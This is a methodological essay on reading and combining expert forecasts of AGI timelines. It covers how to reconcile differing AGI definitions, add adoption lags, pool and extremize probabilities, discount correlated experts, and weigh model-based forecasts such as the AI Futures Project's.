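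The LEAP and AI Impacts respondents disagree by more than their dates suggest, unless something other than the lists of tasks explains the gap. LEAP requires the system to be on sale and the panel to recognise it, while AI Impacts asked only about feasibility. Some AI Impacts respondents may have taken "human workers" to mean average workers, a lower standard than LEAP's 90th percentile. The HLMI date may also be too early because respondents didn't think hard enough about the most difficult tasks. Müller and Bostrom's definition can't be ranked against LEAP's in this way, because their machine could qualify through competence in manual professions while failing at some office jobs.

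One milestone requires another only if the first can't happen without the second. Whether AI must reach AGI before it can take over half of all office jobs depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI means being able to do 90% of office jobs, firms could hand over half of them before AGI, while AI still can't do a quarter of them.

### Adding a lag

When one event normally follows another, a reader can estimate the time between them. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives a median of 2034 for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He separately forecasts the lag until AI actually does half of them, giving a 25% chance that it is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten.

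Alexander starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in them. He halves that figure because AI has so far spread faster than computers did at the same stage. A firm that wanted computers also had to hire people to install and secure them, whereas AGI could do much of that work itself. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer wait, although he notes that it has delayed the driverless-taxi company Waymo by only about five years.

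This is close to the event the university cares about. Medians can't simply be added, so adding ten years to 2034 doesn't necessarily give a 50% chance by 2044. Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 30 years. The median for each stage is 2 years, but the whole project takes 4 years or less only if neither stage takes 30, which has a chance of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The median for the whole project is 31 years, because a long delay in either stage is enough to make the total long.

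The correct calculation goes through the possible dates for AGI and asks, for each, how likely it is that the remaining time is enough:

P(target by t) = sum over years *a* of P(AGI in a) × P(lag ≤ t − a, given AGI in a).

To apply this roughly to Alexander's forecast, divide his AGI dates into four equally likely cases: 2027, 2031, 2040 and some time after 2045. These would leave 17, 13, 4 and no years before 2044. A straight line between his two figures for the lag gives a 29% chance that four years is enough. He gives no figure beyond ten years, so suppose that the chance is 60% for thirteen years and 65% for seventeen. The total is

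¼ × (65% + 60% + 29% + 0%) ≈ 39%.

For the chance by 2044 to be 50%, the chances for thirteen and seventeen years would have to average about 85%, much higher than his 50% for ten. So the university should read his forecast as roughly 40% by 2044.

The 39% figure assumes that the length of the lag is independent of when AGI arrives, but the two could easily be linked. If AGI came early because AI had begun to improve itself, it might also be unusually good at helping firms adopt it, which would raise the figure. Alexander's median time from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields is only four years, so on his view superhuman systems will probably be available before AGI has finished spreading. This is also why he declines to give a 75% figure for the lag, because he thinks other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

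It is best to take the lag from the same source as the date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. A straight line between these two points reaches 50% about 24 years after HLMI. Alexander's four years is for a somewhat different step, but it clearly reflects an expectation of much faster progress. Adding it to a survey's HLMI date would produce a forecast that neither he nor the respondents would accept.

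Readers also need to add a lag when a source forecasts something narrower than AGI. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that predicts when the "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. A reader who wants a date for the automation of all office work has to add time for everything that isn't programming. The result wouldn't independently support Alexander's date, because he says he mostly defers to the timelines of the AI Futures Project, which built the model.

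### When nobody has said what AGI means

Many forecasts in interviews and newspapers give a date for "AGI" without a definition, so there is no stated event to convert. A reader can instead list what the expert might have meant and take a weighted average. If each possible meaning is *d*, then

P(target by t) = sum over meanings *d* of P(the expert meant d) × P(target by t, given the forecast read as d).

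Suppose an expert says on a podcast that there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2032, and a reader wants to know the chance that AI will be able to do 90% of office jobs by 2035.

| Possible meaning of "AGI" | Chance the expert meant this | Chance of the target by 2035, read this way | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
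| Can do 90% of office jobs | 35% | 60% | 21% |
| Can do every job, including physical ones | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **about 45%** |

If the expert meant the target itself, the 50% chance by 2032 rises a little with three more years. If the expert meant every job, the ordering rule implies that the target has at least a 50% chance by 2032, and probably more. The easiest meaning gives the lowest figure, because an expert who gives an easier system only even odds of existing by 2032 should be more doubtful about the harder target.

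All the numbers in the middle columns are guesses, so it helps to vary them. Changing the weights to 20%, 50% and 30% raises the total from 45% to about 58%. The total stays between 25% and 75% whatever the weights. If those limits would lead to different decisions, the reader should try to find out what the expert meant before refining the weights.

The expert's statements about current AI are a good clue to what they mean by AGI. Someone who expects AGI years from now can't mean a level they believe today's models have already reached. If this expert also said that current models match a well-trained person on a wide range of tasks, we would remove the first row, and the total would rise to about 65%.

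### Fifteen forecasters on one chart

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) takes the simpler approach of putting fifteen forecasters' median dates on one chart, under one definition: "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". The forecasters include Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Yoshua Bengio, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself, a company that sells AI research and forecasting tools. FutureSearch concedes that the shared definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them, and says it included everyone whose definition it judged close enough to be informative.

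The Metaculus forecast shows how much a definition can differ from the chart's. Its general AI test requires a system to assemble a detailed model car, which isn't purely cognitive work, but doesn't require AI to be cheaper than people. Either event could happen without the other, so the ordering rule can't show whether the Metaculus date is too early or too late for the chart. The chart's own wording is also inconsistent. Its title refers to *all* cognitive labour and its definition to *most* of it, while its caption gives dates for when the work "will be fully automated", which happens later than when it could be automated.

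The chart is therefore poor evidence that one forecaster expects faster progress than another. It is better evidence of how each forecaster's view has changed, because a badly fitting definition affects a person's old and new dates alike if it stays the same. According to FutureSearch, most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, several moved them later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again.

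Even this pattern is uncertain. FutureSearch rounded the dates when forecasts were made to four points in time, so a change made in January 2026 could appear under "late 2025". A forecaster who lengthened their timeline that month might then count as part of the 2025 pattern instead of as an exception to the 2026 one. The chart also includes only people who publish precise forecasts and revise them, and they may react to news more than other experts do.

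### When to leave the forecasts alone

Adjusting a forecast to match another definition replaces a known difference in wording with an estimate, which can make the comparison worse. Repeating the calculation with reasonable low and high values is a simple way to check. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to be able to do most office work by 2034, and another expects it to be doing that work by 2044. If the lag between ability and use could reasonably be anything from three to twenty years, the first forecast becomes a date between 2037 and 2054. That seventeen-year range is wider than the original ten-year gap and includes 2044, so the adjustment can't show whether the two forecasters disagree. It would be more honest to report both forecasts with their definitions.

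Forecasts that use different definitions can often be compared by how they change over time, as long as each source keeps its question the same. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The AI Impacts dates for HLMI and FAOL both moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. We can see that all three forecasts moved in the same direction without converting them to one scale, which would take a lot of guesswork.

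A forecast of the event that matters is better still. For readers who want to know when AI will transform society, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel directly about AI's impact by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to a "technology of the century" such as electricity, 24% to a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and 11% that it would be greater still. That adds up to a 70% chance of an impact at least on the scale of electricity by 2040, while the same panel gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Most of these experts evidently expect very large effects from AI that falls short of AGI, so a reader who estimated the date of those effects by adding a decade or two to LEAP's date for AGI would put them decades too late.

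## How much weight should the experts' dates get?

A reader who has converted an expert's forecast to the event she cares about still has to decide how far to move towards it. His forecast is evidence about that event. Its force depends on how much likelier he is to give it if the event is coming than if it isn't. In terms of odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't),

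new odds = old odds × P(report | event) / P(report | no event).

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2045, and a researcher tells her that it will. If he would say so 60% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it was false, her odds double from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, and her probability rises to 67%. If he would say so 60% of the time either way, she should stay at 50%, however distinguished he is.

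### Why a date might deserve little weight

The ratio in that formula can be close to 1 because the expert answered a different question, because he knows little about the right one, or because the reader has already taken his knowledge into account. These cases call for different responses, and not all of them are reasons to discount him.

When a survey asked a different question from the reader's, she should convert the answer to fit her question rather than just give it less weight. Suppose she puts the chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2045 at 50%, and a survey gives a 30% chance that it will be able to do *every* job by then. If she gives the 30% only a small weight because she dislikes the strict definition, she will still lower her estimate a little. But AI that can do every job can also do most office work, so the same respondents must put the chance for most office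 work at 30% or more. They might well put it at 70%, in which case she should raise her estimate.

Converting dates to a common definition of AI doesn't correct for an expert's weak knowledge. A researcher who judges the distance to AGI by how hard his own problem feels may say "decades" whether AGI is five years away or fifty. His date deserves little weight even if he understood the definition perfectly.

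Whether an expert's date adds new information depends on what the reader already knows as well as on the expert's evidence. A reader who has studied METR's measurements of what AI can do learns very little from a date based on them, while a newcomer learns a lot. Readers can easily count the same evidence twice without noticing, because their own estimates often come from news reports about the surveys they are now consulting.

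### Averaging the answers

A reader needs to combine a group's answers into one number before deciding how much weight to give the group. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes two standard ways to do this. A linear pool averages the probabilities, while a logarithmic pool averages their log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and converts the result back to a probability. Log-odds are 0 at 50%, negative below it and positive above it, with no upper or lower limit.

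Suppose one expert gives AGI by 2045 a 2% chance and another gives it 50%. The linear pool, which averages the probabilities, is 26%. Averaging the log-odds instead is the same as multiplying the two experts' odds, 1/49 and 1, and taking the square root. That gives odds of 1/7, or a probability of 12.5%.

The logarithmic pool is lower because very small probabilities affect it more than they affect the linear pool. If the doubter had said 0.1% instead of 2%, the linear pool would have dropped only from 26% to 25%, but the logarithmic pool would have dropped to 3%. That is reasonable when the doubter has thought hard about the difference, since an estimate of one in a thousand requires far stronger evidence than one in fifty. It's a bad property in a survey that people fill in quickly, because a single answer of 0% makes the logarithmic pool zero.

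Many AI Impacts respondents gave full automation of labor a near-zero probability even by the end of this century. A logarithmic pool of their answers would depend largely on whether the analyst replaced each 0% with 1% or with 0.1%. The linear pool or the median is safer for such a survey. Averaging log-odds suits a small panel whose members are used to thinking about rare events.

### Pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%

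Any average of experts' answers falls between the lowest and the highest, which can be too cautious. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) shows why with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each watch a different flip, and both see heads. Each should then put the chance of heads at 2/3, so any average of their answers is also 2/3. But the right answer given both flips is 3/4.

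If both had watched the *same* flip, 2/3 would have been right. So averaging experts' estimates makes sense when their evidence overlaps, but when it is separate, the right method is closer to adding the evidence up.

Forecasters deal with this by *extremizing*, which means moving a pooled forecast closer to 0% or 100%. A common method, which *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* describes, raises the pooled odds to a power *d* greater than 1:

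extremized odds = (pooled odds)ᵈ.

In the coin example the pooled odds are 2 and the right odds are 3, so *d* should be about 1.6. With *d* = 2, a pooled forecast of 70% would become 84%.

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give another reason to extremize. Someone who ought to say 98% can be far too low but at most two points too high, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. The median doesn't have this problem, and arguably neither does the average of log-odds, so an analyst who already uses the median has less reason to extremize.

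Extremizing has worked well on collections of geopolitical questions, where forecasters often know different things. But the analyst has to choose *d*, and *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that extremizing doesn't always improve a forecast. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average of a team that works closely together needs little extremizing, while forecasts from widely different sources need a lot. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that as experts share more information, their average should be extremized less, and more often should be made less extreme instead. AI researchers read the same papers and try the same products, so they are more like the close-knit team.

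Differences in the question cause larger errors. Suppose two researchers give a 20% chance that AI will be able to do every job by 2045, and two others give a 60% chance that it will be able to do most office work by then. A careless analyst files all four forecasts under "AGI by 2045", averages them to 40% and extremizes with *d* = 2, which gives 31%. But both people who forecast office work thought it more likely than not, and the other two might agree with them. If their evidence was separate, the office-work forecast should have risen above 60%. The analyst lowered it instead by treating low answers to a stricter question as evidence against the office-work forecast.

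Extremizing timelines has a further problem, even when everyone answers the same question. It lowers every probability before the year when the forecast reaches 50% and raises every probability after it. The 2023 AI Impacts respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Extremizing with *d* = 2 leaves the 50% unchanged but reduces the 10% to 1.2%, nearly ruling out an early arrival without any new evidence against it.

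In theory, extremizing should push away from the *prior*, the probability someone would give before seeing the experts' evidence, which is 50% only in special cases like the coin. One could estimate a prior for the fall of a government from how often governments fall, but nobody has a comparable figure for AGI by 2045. Extremizing a timeline survey is therefore a bad idea, at least until someone can defend both the prior and the size of the push.

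### What 1,580 researchers are worth

The latest AI Impacts survey had 1,580 respondents, but their answers are weaker evidence than that number suggests if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Think of each expert's error as having a shared part, which comes from papers and assumptions that everyone has in common, and a private part. Averaging many answers cancels most of the private errors and leaves the shared one untouched. If each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*, the average of *n* experts has an error variance of

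σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of *m* independent experts would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out how many independent experts would provide as much information as a group whose opinions are correlated.

| Experts asked | Worth if r = 0.05 | Worth if r = 0.2 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
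|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,580 | 19.8 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

If the correlation between experts is r, their answers are worth at most 1/r independent experts, however many people respond. At a correlation of 0.2, going from 100 respondents to 1,580 adds about a fifth of one independent expert. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) describe the value of an additional correlated expert as "usually very little" in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*.

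The formula assumes that all the experts are estimating the same quantity and are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that no expert's errors are biased in a known direction. Clemen and Winkler paid special attention to errors with a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution, partly because it makes the mathematics manageable. Answers about AGI fit that distribution badly, since some people give dates thousands of years away and others say "never". The figures of 5 and 2 are best read as a warning about the size of the effect.

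Nobody can measure *r* for AGI dates, because that would require many AGI-like events with known dates. Broomell and Budescu collect figures from other fields in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*. Thirteen managers and sales staff forecasting *Time* magazine's advertising pages had an average correlation of 0.60. Studies of medical experts found 0.76 to 0.79, and studies of economic modelling 0.82 to 0.96. But these are correlations between the experts' judgements, not their errors, and two people who are always right agree perfectly without sharing any error. The *r* in the table could therefore be much lower.

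AI forecasters still seem to share a lot of error. Both groups in the 2022 tournament missed in the same direction on every benchmark. The forecast date for HLMI also moved 13 years between two AI Impacts surveys a year apart, which would be strange if each respondent had relied on separate evidence, so a correlation of 0.2 between their errors doesn't look too high.

We can't estimate the experts' shared error from the spread of their answers, so a survey's margin of error doesn't include it. Suppose 1,580 dates scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 30 years. If the errors were independent, the average would typically be off by less than a year. If the correlation between errors, *r*, is 0.2, the shared error alone has a standard deviation of 15 years, and if *r* is 0.5, that rises to 30 years.

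Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power are different methods, but the people behind them react to the same news. ChatGPT and its successors surprised both survey respondents and market traders, and modellers watch the same releases. The methods are therefore not independent in the way Sarma and colleagues assume when they argue that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in all three. The agreement shows that the news was striking, but it is much weaker evidence that everyone has interpreted it correctly.

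A different kind of source can add more than another thousand researchers. If two large groups have a correlation of 0.5 within each group but only 0.1 between them, either group alone is worth two independent experts, while the average of the two groups is worth 3.3. Broomell and Budescu describe a similar result by Robin Hogarth, who found that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation is better than simply adding the most accurate individuals. For someone who already has the AI Impacts survey, a good next source would be economists or a quantitative model.

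None of this measures how good five independent experts would be at predicting timing. Five would be plenty if each knew a lot about it, but even all 1,580 would be no help if none of them knew anything.

### Giving experts a test first

So far all the experts have counted equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a way to weight them by performance. Alongside the real question, each expert answers test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each test question, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

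With 20 test questions, an expert whose probabilities are sound should have about one true value fall below their lowest figure, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above their highest. The analyst calculates how plausible the actual split would be if the expert's probabilities were right, then multiplies that by a score that is higher for narrower ranges. If eight of the 20 true values fall outside the expert's lowest and highest figures, when about two should, the expert gets almost no weight, even if their ranges are narrow.

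Cooke and his colleagues have used the method in dozens of studies, on subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanoes, and report that it usually beats giving every expert equal weight. A fair comparison uses test questions that played no part in setting the weights, because otherwise the method is partly tested on the same answers used to fit it. Robert Clemen made that comparison on some of the earlier studies and found a much less clear advantage. Cooke and his colleagues have since reported better results on such questions, so the method probably helps where good test questions exist, though by less than the early comparisons suggested.

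Cooke (2025) found in *Wisdom or Madness* that how much experts agreed did not predict how well their panel performed on questions with known answers. This is a reason not to give dates more weight just because experts agree on them. Adding experts improved a panel's calibration but increased its average percentage error, because a few experts make enormous errors and a larger panel is more likely to include one of them.

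The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) already scores its members' benchmark forecasts and asks the same people about AGI. Their accuracy on benchmarks is an imperfect guide to how much weight their AGI dates should get, because a person can be good at predicting next year's test scores without knowing which problems will delay general AI for decades.

The other difficulty is that benchmark results are correlated. AI experts gave each of the four AI results in the 2022 tournament between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters gave it. The four results were closer to one large surprise than to four independent tests, so odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 in the experts' favour are more accurate than the roughly 65 to 1 obtained by multiplying the four ratios. Someone who expected rapid progress in everything, for no good reason, would also have outperformed the superforecasters.

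Forecasts of benchmark scores could still reveal which experts give ranges that are far too narrow, a habit that plausibly carries over to longer forecasts. A better test would add questions about warehouse robots, electricity use, drug approvals and office work, so that an expert couldn't do well on all of them because of one lucky belief. Until many such questions have resolved, the results could justify ignoring a badly overconfident expert, but not ranking the rest by how well they can predict when AGI will arrive.

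### An update, worked through

Suppose that a reader's own probability for some event by 2045 is 50%, that the pooled expert figure is 30%, and that she gives the experts a weight of 0.3. In log-odds, her 50% is 0 and their 30% is ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. The weighted average is

0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−0.85) ≈ −0.25,

which converts back to about 44%.

Then she notices that the experts were forecasting a stricter event than hers, and estimates that they would have given her event a 40% chance. The log-odds of 40% are −0.41, so the weighted average is −0.12 and her answer becomes about 47%. The table shows other combinations.

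| Experts' figure for her event | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | 44% | 38% |
| 40% | 49% | 47% | 44% |
| 60% | 51% | 53% | 56% |

Getting the definition wrong can matter as much as getting the weight wrong. At a weight of 0.3, correcting the experts' figure from 30% to 60% raises her answer by nine points, from below 50% to above it. Doubling the weight to 0.6 without that correction would move her answer further in the wrong direction.

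The 0.3 is only an illustration, but it assumes a lot about her own estimate, which gets the other 0.7. If her errors and the experts' are independent and roughly normal on the log-odds scale, the best weights are proportional to 1/variance. A weight of 0.3 then means that the experts' pooled figure has more than twice the error variance of her own estimate. That might be true if she has spent months on the evidence. If her 50% comes from a few headlines, the experts should probably get most of the weight, even allowing for the errors they share. If she got her 50% from reading this survey, she should give the survey no further weight, because her estimate already reflects it.

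### Should a reader defer at all?

Philosophers have argued about a simpler version of this problem, in which two people who are equally well informed and reason equally well disagree. *Conciliationists*, including Adam Elga and David Christensen, hold that each should move substantially towards the other's view. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally reliable at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. Neither is justified in insisting on their own figure, because before doing the sum each would have said the other was just as likely to be right.

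Elga's rule is that when you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should match the probability you would have given, before working through the problem, to being right if the two of you disagreed. That probability is 50% for a peer and lower for a better-informed expert, so by the same reasoning a layperson should move most of the way toward the expert's view.

The friends in the restaurant are adding up the same bill. Two LEAP panelists who share the same evidence and definition but give 2035 and 2060 are in a similar position, and conciliation seems right for them. Ana and Ben were in a different position because they meant different things by AGI. If Ana is 95% sure that AGI in her sense exists and Ben is 10% sure that it exists in his, moving to about 50% would leave each of them with a worse answer to the question they had in mind.

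Probably the best objection to conciliation is Thomas Kelly's, that it ignores the quality of the reasoning. If one researcher allowed for the limits of electricity supply and the other forgot to, the careful one shouldn't move a sound estimate halfway toward a mistaken one. Conciliationists reply that careless people feel just as careful as careful people do. That reply is strong when neither researcher can see the other's reasoning, but weaker once both have explained it.

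Elga also accepts that the rule gives little guidance when two people disagree about many connected questions, because neither has to regard the other as a peer on any one of them. This applies to AI timelines, where researchers who expect AGI soon and those who expect it late often also disagree about whether language models understand anything and whether benchmarks measure ability. Each camp can then decide that the other's members aren't peers and keep its own dates, which is suspiciously convenient.

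Other people give more weight to an expert's reasons and models than to the date. Two experts can both say 2040, one because she expects current methods to run out of data and the other because he expects regulators to intervene. Readers need those reasons to know what news should change their minds. But readers who can't judge a technical argument may pick the most fluent one. Reasons don't always settle a dispute either, since colleagues with the same data still disagree about timelines.

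A reader has to give an expert's date some weight, because she can't test an argument about chip supply, for example, if she knows nothing about chips. But to decide how much, she needs to know something about his reasons, which show which question he answered and whether she has already counted his evidence.

### A forecast with its reasons attached

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes both its dates and the model behind them. Its *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 gave 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding. In January 2026 The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that the group had pushed its dates back by about three years, with superintelligence now forecast for 2034. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, then moved his median for an Automated Coder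 from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a version of the model simple enough to check by hand. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies, and assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at regular intervals. In August, Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028.

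Anyone who disagrees with this date can identify which number behind it they dispute, which they can't do with a survey's 2047. A METR trial found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought that figure too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 makes the date a year later. Keeping 2 but assuming a doubling every ten months moves the date to early 2030.

In August Kokotajlo was also struck that three ways of setting up the full model, based on uplift, revenue and the length of tasks AI can do, gave nearly the same date. He took this as some reason for more confidence, but it is a small one because the same person had guessed the inputs for all three.

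Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has sped up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

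All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. At roughly that point, a company would rather have AI researchers and no human ones than a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a reader who thinks a slowdown is likely should lower these probabilities.

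They reached the 2027 date by several routes. Extrapolating AI's "research taste", its ability to choose which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by AI gives late 2027. Extrapolating staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to simulated histories that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

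Almost all of these methods start from METR's report or from what Anthropic says about itself, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. If six such methods had errors correlated at 0.8, they would be worth 1.2 independent ones. The February date also comes from a small set of the model's scenarios that once looked improbable. A result that the model gave less than a 4% chance can mean that one of those scenarios is happening, or that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and came to no strong conclusions.

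In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. METR's report was mostly old information to people who already believed the companies, so they should have updated only a little, but people who had dismissed the companies as self-interested should have updated a lot, because outsiders with access to internal data had now confirmed the claims. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part most likely to push the date back.

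LEAP's experts gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so they and the AI Futures Project disagree about far more than definitions. The AI Futures Project's standard, matching top experts at all white-collar work, is if anything higher than LEAP's, though LEAP also limits the cost and requires a product on sale. But LEAP's panel answered in April and May, before METR's report came out, and a survey that predates important evidence deserves less weight, regardless of who took part.

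The model also deserves real weight, because its assumptions are open and a few of them can be checked within months, but it shouldn't replace everything else. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has independently validated the influential models of AI progress, and in under two years this model's date for automated coding has moved from 2027 to around 2030 and most of the way back. Revising in both directions is honest, but it shows how much a single new input can change the answer.

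### Some weight for every group

According to the 80,000 Hours review of forecasts, each group of experts has different weaknesses, so its author puts some weight on all of them rather than picking one. The review states its conclusion in words: experts think AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, but many expect it to take much longer.

That sentence isn't based on a formula, and the review's dates for a 25% chance of AGI show why. They are 2026 for company leaders, 2027 for Metaculus, about 2029 for the Samotsvety forecasters, about 2032 for published researchers and 2047 for the superforecasters of 2022. The average is 2032 and the median is 2029, but the groups used several definitions and answered at different times over about two years, so neither number is a forecast of any one event. The superforecasters' date affects the average most and is also the oldest estimate. Dropping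 any one group would leave "a realistic possibility" unchanged but could shift the average substantially.

80,000 Hours compares the position to a plane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say won't. Nobody should board it just because experts disagree. The comparison works as advice about what to do, because boarding would be disastrous if the 30% are right. But the severity of an explosion doesn't make it more likely, so anyone who wants a probability still has to ask what each side knows about the plane.

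Giving weight to every group also counts some people's judgements more than once when the groups overlap. Eli Lifland is one of the leaders of Samotsvety, worked on *AI 2027* and is the lead author of the AI Futures Project's November update. Scott Alexander mostly defers to that project. A reader who gave separate weight to Samotsvety, the AI Futures Project and Alexander would count some of Lifland's judgements three times.
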